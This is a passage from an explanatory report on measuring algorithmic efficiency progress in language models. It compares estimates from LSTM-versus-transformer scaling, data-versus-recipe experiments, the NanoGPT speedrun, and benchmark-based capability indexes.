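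Beck and colleagues have some interest in the result, since three of the five work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, and one of them co-invented the LSTM. They also mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. But their runs are far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. The xLSTM uses many ideas from the transformer, including its alternating layers and a way to process many tokens in parallel, so the runs do not show that the LSTM of 2017 was any good. They do suggest that the 725x gain comes from a whole package of design changes, and that attention itself may not be essential to it.

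### Who gets credit for the growing gain

Suppose a developer switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and then only scaled up. By Gundlach and colleagues' original figures, the transformer's efficiency gain was 91x in 2017 and about 2,700x in 2023, counting the Chinchilla correction. Compute grew about 5,500-fold over the same six years. If one counts the better algorithms first, they contribute 91x and compute contributes the rest, so algorithms account for 27% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If one counts the compute first, algorithms contribute 2,700x and account for 48%. The two estimates of the algorithms' contribution differ by a factor of 30, a gain that required both the transformer and the extra compute.

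*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* would not count this factor as algorithmic progress. The post, which was written quickly and disclaims any expertise, guesses that apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. That allows for a larger gain than the 2.6x that Gundlach and colleagues found for innovations whose gain is constant.

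Forethought calculated what would have happened if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155x instead of 21,400x, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155x is the switch to the transformer, which happened once. Without it, about 2.6x remains for eight years of work. (Gundlach and colleagues say in one place that progress at $10^{18}$ FLOP amounted to only 20x. This is hard to reconcile with a gain of 28x from the transformer alone at $10^{17}$.)

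The case for crediting the algorithm is that a developer who wanted an LSTM to match a 2023 transformer would have had to pay for all of the extra compute, if the extrapolation is right. But the invention may itself have depended on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. Forethought adds that such algorithms are easier to notice at larger scales. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would have beaten a well-tuned LSTM by a wide margin, so someone would have found the architecture eventually.

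There may be no correct way to divide the credit, and for many purposes none is needed. A forecast should include the factor of 30 only if it assumes that compute keeps growing. Forecasters have started to separate that factor from the 2.6x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the 2.6x its own rate of 0.09 per year, continuously compounded, compared with 0.99 for the eight-month estimate.

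### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which algorithm new models are compared with. For example, if a modern transformer with mixture of experts is trained each year with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The same models are 2x as efficient as an ordinary transformer every year, so the growth rate under that comparison is zero.

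Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could measure exponential progress relative to the LSTM indefinitely without improving on the models they already have. Any estimate that uses a fixed old baseline has this problem. The LSTM is therefore the wrong baseline for estimating how much better next year's algorithms will be than this year's.

The growth rate of zero in this example depends on the assumption that mixture of experts has a constant gain, which is probably wrong. Forethought cites one scaling study that found a gain of 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP. In both studies, the gain increased with compute. The estimates differ widely, but either trend would give modern transformers a positive growth rate even relative to ordinary ones.

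A reader's comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post that introduced the paper, argues that the 2x may be too low because mixture-of-experts models need more text per active parameter than ordinary transformers, and many comparisons train both on the same amount. The commenter reads a January 2025 study as showing that, when each kind of model is trained on its optimal amount of data, the gain is about 3x for models that use 1/8 of their experts at a time and 6x for those that use 1/32.

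## How much of the gain comes from better data

Most of the innovations measured so far change the network or how it learns, but training text has improved too. In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to separate these gains by training models with old and new recipes on old and new text. At their largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. But their models were tiny by current standards, and changing both the data and the recipe reduced compute by much less than the product of those two figures.

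### Why data counts as "algorithms"

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are remainders, like the Solow residual, so they credit algorithms with gains that came from better training text.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that forecasters should treat data as a third term alongside compute and algorithms. Its main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3, which have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people test. A larger dataset also takes more compute to train on, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admits to arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and proposes to settle the question by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and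 on 2025 data, at equal compute.

How much of an estimated gain comes from better data depends on how the estimate measures performance. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data only slightly lowers perplexity on a fixed text. If so, the eight-month estimate of Ho and colleagues, which uses perplexity, includes little gain from better data, while estimates based on benchmark scores include a lot. Byrnes probably understates the effect of data on perplexity. In the GPT-3 reimplementation that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by about a third. New training text that resembles the test can greatly improve either perplexity or benchmark scores.

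Data progress is also hard to separate from algorithmic progress. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that an algorithm selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web text. Patel and Han count this kind of filtering as data progress.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han took one public recipe and one public corpus of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the learning-rate schedule and the initial settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web, and a trained classifier chose its text as likely to improve a model.

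They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. They tuned the learning rate and gave every model the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens.

The models were then scored on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The gain from a new corpus or recipe is the horizontal gap between the old and new curves when score is plotted against compute.

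| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0x | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x | 38 months |
| Product of the two | 44x | 1.88x | 13 months |
| Both, measured together | about 15x | 1.57x | 18 months |

Patel and Han describe the gain from data (12.0x) as 3.24 times the gain from recipes (3.7x). Because the two gains multiply, a logarithmic scale suits them, and on that scale data accounts for about 66% of the 44x total.

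The 44x figure is an overestimate. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, efficiency rose by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If the separate gains of 12x from data and 3.7x from the recipe were also measured from the 2019 pair, switching the data first leaves 1.25x for the recipe, while switching the recipe first leaves about 4x for the data. Averaging over the two orders, as with the Shapley values for image classifiers, attributes about 70% of the gain to data.

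The overlap may be compatible with their finding that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because that finding is about benchmark scores rather than compute. They trained all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and modelled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. These additive effects explained 88% of the variance in scores, and interactions and noise accounted for the rest. Effects that add up in benchmark points would multiply when converted into compute if scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but benchmark scores often don't.

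Two results in the grid are odd. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, a later open model, scored worse than GPT-2's at $10^{19}$ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The corpora might have ranked quite differently on a benchmark of programming or legal questions, so the 12x figure for data is specific to this test.

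In March 2026, Gundlach had guessed at a lower figure of 2x to 4x for better text alone, with the size of the dataset held fixed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 XL's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, by training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The original model probably processed about 100 billion. Much of that reduction may come from how the developers used their data rather than from its quality, because OpenAI seems to have trained on the same text about ten times.

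Repetition of training data probably does not explain Patel and Han's larger figure. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs roughly 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that.

### Why large models may differ

Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models. Useless pages take up capacity that a small model needs for better text, while a large model has capacity to spare. Large models also need far more text, because developers now train leading models on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run. A developer who filtered the web strictly would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality.

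Better recipes, on the other hand, may matter more at larger scales. As models, contexts and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Patel and Han argue that much of model research has gone into removing these obstacles, and that its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable at all. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure that contribution, because if GPT-2's recipe fails at $10^{25}$ FLOP, no amount of compute would let it match a newer recipe that works at that scale.

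The experiment also leaves out other kinds of progress. The models share a tokenizer and a fixed context length, so it can't capture gains from improving either. Most of the corpora are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the 12x comes from choosing text better, not from text written by paid experts or generated by other AI models. Patel and Han note that developers can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed stock of text. They give the small scale and these omissions as reasons their 1.57x a year is so far below Ho and colleagues' 3x.

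### Byrnes's tenfold estimate

Byrnes reached a similar view of recipes seven months earlier by combining the gains from published innovations. He estimated a total of less than 10x since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. That is roughly the product of up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2x for tricks they did not test.

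Byrnes puts the other sources of progress in four separate categories. The first is better data. The second is methods that made long contexts practical, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is faster execution on particular hardware. He thinks this might give a 20x gain over a careless first version, but it can't keep growing exponentially, because a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time. The fourth includes reinforcement learning and other changes that he doesn't think fit an efficiency measure.

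As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project by Karpathy. In early 2026 nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for 73 dollars, compared with about 43,000 dollars in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, which Byrnes splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{6}_{\text{hardware}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithm}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{faster execution}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{data}} = 600$$

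The factors for data and the learning algorithm are close to what Patel and Han later measured. But Byrnes chose them to fit the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024, which would leave 60x for everything else instead of 100x.

One reader replied that Gundlach and colleagues had counted far too few innovations. They had deliberately stopped at mid-2023, and the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many methods they did not test. The reader argued that one of these, the optimizer Muon, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. The reader also compared model families on HellaSwag, where DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher did so without distillation, and even though it followed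 the 2020 scaling rule that Chinchilla corrected. The reader took this as evidence of large gains from unpublished algorithms.

Byrnes answered that data could explain the difference just as well. Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, which both other families trained on. Patel and Han's grid offers some support for this, since the Pile also did badly there. In any case, the most efficient of the three families is the oldest, so the comparison is evidence about differences between developers, not about progress over time.

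### A race with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to isolating the recipe. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a public collection of web text called FineWeb. They compete to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since everyone uses the same collection, a new record can't come from finding better text.

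| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1x |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15x |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31x |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68x |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | about 400x |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds within three months.

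The evaluation group METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify the 77 records up to March 2026. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x of the 31x, adaptations of existing ideas contributed 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the contest contributed 1.6x. One record cut the time by about 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released library for computing attention.

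Many of the early gains therefore came from catching up with research that others had already done. The starting point was close to a 2019 model, so although the 31-fold gain took under two years, algorithms did not improve 31-fold in that time. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6x a year.

Most later steps were small. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists them from January 2025 on:

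- Lowering a cap on the network's output scores cut the time from 214.2 to 204 seconds.
- NorMuon, a variant of the Muon optimizer, cut it from 141.5 to 140.7 seconds.
- A table that gives the network extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens cut it from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds.
- Narrower attention, together with lower-precision arithmetic in more of the network, cut it from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds.
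- A bundle of changes, including a much larger table of token sequences and a new set of optimizers, cut it from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds.

Brunborg's step to 6.7 seconds weakens the claim that the contest holds data fixed. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often followed a given sequence. The network receives these tokens as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

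A model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on passages from *Moby-Dick*, the Book of Revelation and other texts that appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain, however, came from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. The collection of text is unchanged, but the model now draws on much more of it than it trains on. Looking up repeated phrases lowers the loss but may do little for a model's reasoning, so this sixfold gain is probably weaker evidence of useful efficiency than the earlier records are.

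### Seconds and operations

Because the contest measures time on fixed hardware, not operations, contestants can also gain by keeping the chips busier and using lower-precision arithmetic, which leave the FLOP count unchanged. Timing rules also affect the record. When the organizers changed how they timed the runs, the record at the time rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds with no change in the training method.

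Gundlach asked AI models to estimate the FLOP for each record from its documentation, and concluded that factors other than fewer operations contributed only about 1.1x of the whole speedup. That seems too low. One upgrade of PyTorch, the software library that the contestants use, brought a 9% speedup in 2024, and Brunborg's list includes two more upgrades, worth 2.4% and 1.1%. Together, the three give a 1.13x speedup. Other changes may have made the chips less busy and cancelled part of that gain. Even so, the non-FLOP share would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion that most of the speedup up to March 2026 came from fewer operations.

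The starting code was already highly optimized, so the contest doesn't capture savings from before 2024. To estimate those, Gundlach compared the original GPT-2 XL, which cost $43,000 to $50,000 to train, with Karpathy's 2024 replication, which cost $672. Dividing the original cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations leaves about $1,400 to $1,700. The remaining factor of about 2 would come from faster execution, but the details of the original run are uncertain enough that this factor could be negligible or several times larger.

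Whitfill's estimate is much higher. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach agree on a FLOP saving of 1.6x to 1.7x a year since 2019, or roughly 30x in total. Whitfill puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707x, which leaves more than 20x for faster execution. Training GPT-2 quickly on one machine leaves more room for such savings than a large training run does. According to the reader who challenged Byrnes, Megatron-LM achieved 30% of peak chip speed in 2019 and four later large runs achieved between 38% and 55%, an improvement of less than 2x. Much of the engineering work over those years went into offsetting the delays that come with larger clusters.

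### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the adjustment across its directions, so that a few strong ones don't dominate.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Earlier comparisons often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, partly because they used a badly tuned AdamW. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a common recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Comparing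 two optimizers partway through training was also misleading, because the one that was behind could finish ahead.

A separate track of the speedrun shows how hard it is to improve on an optimizer that people have already tuned. Contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial parameters and some other settings, and they compete to use the fewest training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using around 14,000 hours of chip time. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

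The best AI result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 AI models, was 2,726 training steps. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, so people had achieved a total gain of roughly 1.27x. Step counts don't include any extra arithmetic that a better optimizer does within each step.

These results make the 2x figure for Muon look too high, at least for models of around a billion parameters. METR suggests that Muon may be one of the few speedrun inventions whose benefits grow with scale, but Wen and colleagues found that its benefits shrink as models get larger. Their largest model was hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2, so Muon's value in the largest training runs remains uncertain.

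## Estimates from benchmark scores across many models

Controlled experiments like these use small models, and the data behind the eight-month estimate end in 2023. Researchers therefore use benchmark scores to measure progress in the large commercial models released since then. Developers rarely publish losses that outsiders can compare, but benchmark scores are public for hundreds of models and include gains made after pretraining.

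These estimates range from about 3.5x to 60x a year. Much of the spread comes from the choice of models, since some researchers track the most capable ones and others track those that reach a given score with the least compute.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can track progress only for a short period, because models tend to reach its ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark can also be too hard to tell weak models apart. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

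A capability index joins many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which educators use to compare students who sat different exams. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

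Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If one model scores 39% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, the formula gives them abilities of about 140 and about 150, respectively, even though they weren't tested on the same benchmark.

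The difficulties and slopes are not known in advance, so a computer estimates them along with the abilities by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. The *Rosetta Stone* team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer scores.

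The units are arbitrary. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the regularly updated public version, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 on that scale, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

A single score can hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI that month but scored 164 on a separate index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that existing methods do not sufficiently separate a model's scale from its capability. The thesis combines the two in one statistical model and reports better predictions of benchmark scores. However, the ECI does not use compute,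 which is an advantage for measuring efficiency, because comparing ability with compute would be partly circular if the estimate of ability already included compute.

### The sixfold estimate

To get from abilities to a rate of efficiency gain, the *Rosetta Stone* team assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute, $F$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

Here $k$ is the gain in ability when compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and $b_m$ is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$, by the same reasoning as for image classifiers.

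To estimate $k$, the team needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, so they used three families of open models from Meta, with four models in each. Models in the same family share a training recipe, which partly answers Whitfill's objection that developers choose their compute according to how good their algorithms are. The objection still applies to the next step, when the team compared $b$ across developers and years.

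| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | $\Delta b$ per year | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

For the LLaMA row, the gain is $e^{0.30/0.18} = e^{1.67}$, or about 5.3x, which the paper rounds to 5x. The paper's gains come from unrounded coefficients, so this calculation matches the other rows less closely. The average of $k$ over the three families is 0.168. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a central estimate of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6x a year.

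The intervals for the three families together run from 1x to 50x. This range leaves out some uncertainty, because each interval treats $k$ as exactly known although it comes from only four models. A low $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds little to ability, better algorithms must explain more of the progress, and each unit of that progress is equivalent to more compute. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

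The ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year. About 0.30 of that came from better algorithms and data, and the rest from more compute. By the same formula, going from GPT-4's ability to GPT-5's by adding only compute would take about 520 times as much.

The main estimate excludes distilled models because their compute figures leave out the compute used to train the larger models they learned from. Which models are distilled is often not public. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models gives about 5x a year, so excluding them makes little difference to this estimate.

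Other ways of analysing the same data make more difference:

- Estimating $k$ from all models at once gave 2.7x a year. This is probably too low, because the fit credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms.
- A regression on compute and release date together gave 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x.
- Following the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones gave 9x, with estimates from 3x to 40x.
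- Looking directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gave anything from 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x.

### Catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year

The *Rosetta Stone* paper used the direct method as a check, but Aaron Scher based MIRI's estimate on it. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, Scher fitted a line to the logarithm of the record-low compute figures over time. The table lists the nine thresholds that count toward the 60x figure.

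| Score threshold | Period | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 8.6x | 9 |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26x | 8 |
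| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 17x | 8 |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000x | 8 |

Scher chose the weights by judgment. Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives 57x a year, which Scher rounded to 60x. The median, which also includes three higher thresholds with only two models each, is 16x.

The 60x figure depends heavily on the last row, which covers less than seven months. Without that row, the weighted average falls to about 25x. The lines for the lowest thresholds probably start with too much compute. GPT-4 scores 21.5 but is the starting point for all of the first four thresholds, because the dataset has no weaker models from before 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. The line for a score of 20 is the most trustworthy of the nine, because it starts close to GPT-4's actual score and covers more than two years. Its rate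 is 8.6x a year.

The method also tends to pick out errors, because a model with a mistakenly low compute figure appears to set an efficiency record. An early version of the analysis estimated gains of about 200x a year because a couple of database entries were wrong.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and was more capable. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is about 40x a year. But Scher chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient when they came out, so the rate may not be typical.

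Scher's own best guess was lower than the headline figure: 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

### The dispute over inefficient starting points

One reader argued that Scher's result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. People in the field widely believe that Meta and xAI used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later developers could match these models with far less compute without inventing anything. The reader wanted one rate for catching up with such models and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

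Grok 3 sets the starting point for the threshold of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less compute, and algorithms did not improve nearly enough in a week to explain the difference.

When Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The reader conceded that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the drop was significant for two data points. Even without Grok 3, the line for a score of 45 falls by a factor of about 3,000 a year, so seven months is probably too short a period for a trend, whichever model comes first.

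The reader also objected that the method's estimates varied widely with the threshold. With only the most reliable compute figures, they ranged from 1.15x to 19,400x per year. Scher replied that the exact number was uncertain but that most of the range was above the old estimate of 3x.

Scher and the reader disagreed less than it first seemed. Both forecast the least compute anyone would need by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient open model released a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the reader about 13-fold, though the reader thought the index would overstate real catch-up. They also agreed that 3x a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

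### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

Neither estimate allows for lasting differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates these differences from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It measures capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after adjusting for random guessing.

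The paper's regression predicts the log-odds of a model's score $y$, which is $\ln(y/(1-y))$, from its training compute, period of release and developer. Whatever these three leave unexplained counts as specific to the model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. A release between July 2024 and March 2025, compared with one between October 2022 and September 2023, adds 0.692. Shared progress between those periods is therefore worth

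$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

In the regression, progress was less steady than the yearly figure suggests. The effect for the middle period was 0.702, slightly higher than for the last period, so all of the shared progress came early. The estimated gain also depends on the sample. The paper's coefficients imply a gain of 2.2x for the 122 models from major developers, but 51x for the half of those models with the most compute.

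Developers differ by much larger factors. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. This "secret sauce" also includes high-quality datasets and larger models used as teachers, so some of it may be compute that the figures leave out. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how synthetic text (text written by AI models) can improve efficiency.

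Models from the same developer also vary widely. After adjusting for release period, the paper found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The difference was 186-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than any of these differences. The best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression divides the increase as follows:

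| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |

The increase attributed to compute is larger than the total increase because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its compute, date and developer. Overall, the paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

The calculation relies on a guess that GPT-4.5 took $10^{27.6}$ FLOP to train, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The guess comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models. If the true number were $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, compute would contribute about 1.9 instead of 2.9 with the same coefficients, which is still three quarters of the increase. Compute also remained the main driver when the researchers removed all 16 models whose figures came from the website. The finding that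 compute contributed the most therefore seems fairly safe, but its exact share is uncertain.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The same dataset shows much faster catch-up progress. Among major developers, the least compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from $10^{23.1}$ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to $10^{21.4}$ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Shared progress was only 7.5x because the regression describes the average model, while a catch-up estimate follows the most efficient model at each date. That model may come from an unusually good developer or happen to suit the test.

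Frontier progress is how much faster the best models improve because of better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires extending the scaling curve of older algorithms, which *Rosetta Stone* does with $k$. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because that requires only existing models.

Catch-up may be faster than frontier progress because later developers know that a result is possible, may know how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of existing models. But frontier progress could be faster if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns, because a better algorithm at the frontier would then replace a very large amount of compute.

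High catch-up rates are also hard to sustain. At 60x a year, five years of progress would reduce the compute needed nearly 800-million-fold. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that took about the same training compute and did much better on MMLU. It converted the difference in scores into compute and estimated a gain of only 2x to 5x a year.

### Distillation, test preparation and thinking time

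DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took only 3% of the compute to train, an apparent saving of more than 30x. Scher saw no reason to exclude distilled models from an estimate of catch-up progress, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them is reasonable for predicting when a smaller company could match a known capability, but less useful for predicting what the largest developers will achieve next.

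Training on tasks that resemble the tests can also raise scores more than it raises general ability. To check for this, *Rosetta Stone* compared ability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with $k = 0.168$, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute, so the test can't rule out a bias large enough to matter when measuring gains over a year or two.

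Scher's index has a related weakness. It includes recent benchmarks that require models to use software tools, which few developers trained models to do in 2023. Older models therefore get low scores, which newer models can match with less compute.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they use more compute per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. In an estimate that counts only training compute, the extra nine points look like a gain in efficiency. Similarly, the smaller of Scher's two Qwen models cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

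Scher thought running costs were mostly too small to matter for judging catastrophic risks. He cited a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader replied that costs do matter for the most valuable tasks current models can do.

It is unclear how much of the recent progress comes from reasoning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. It found an acceleration in three measures of capability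 but not in a fourth based only on WeirdML.

### Missing compute figures

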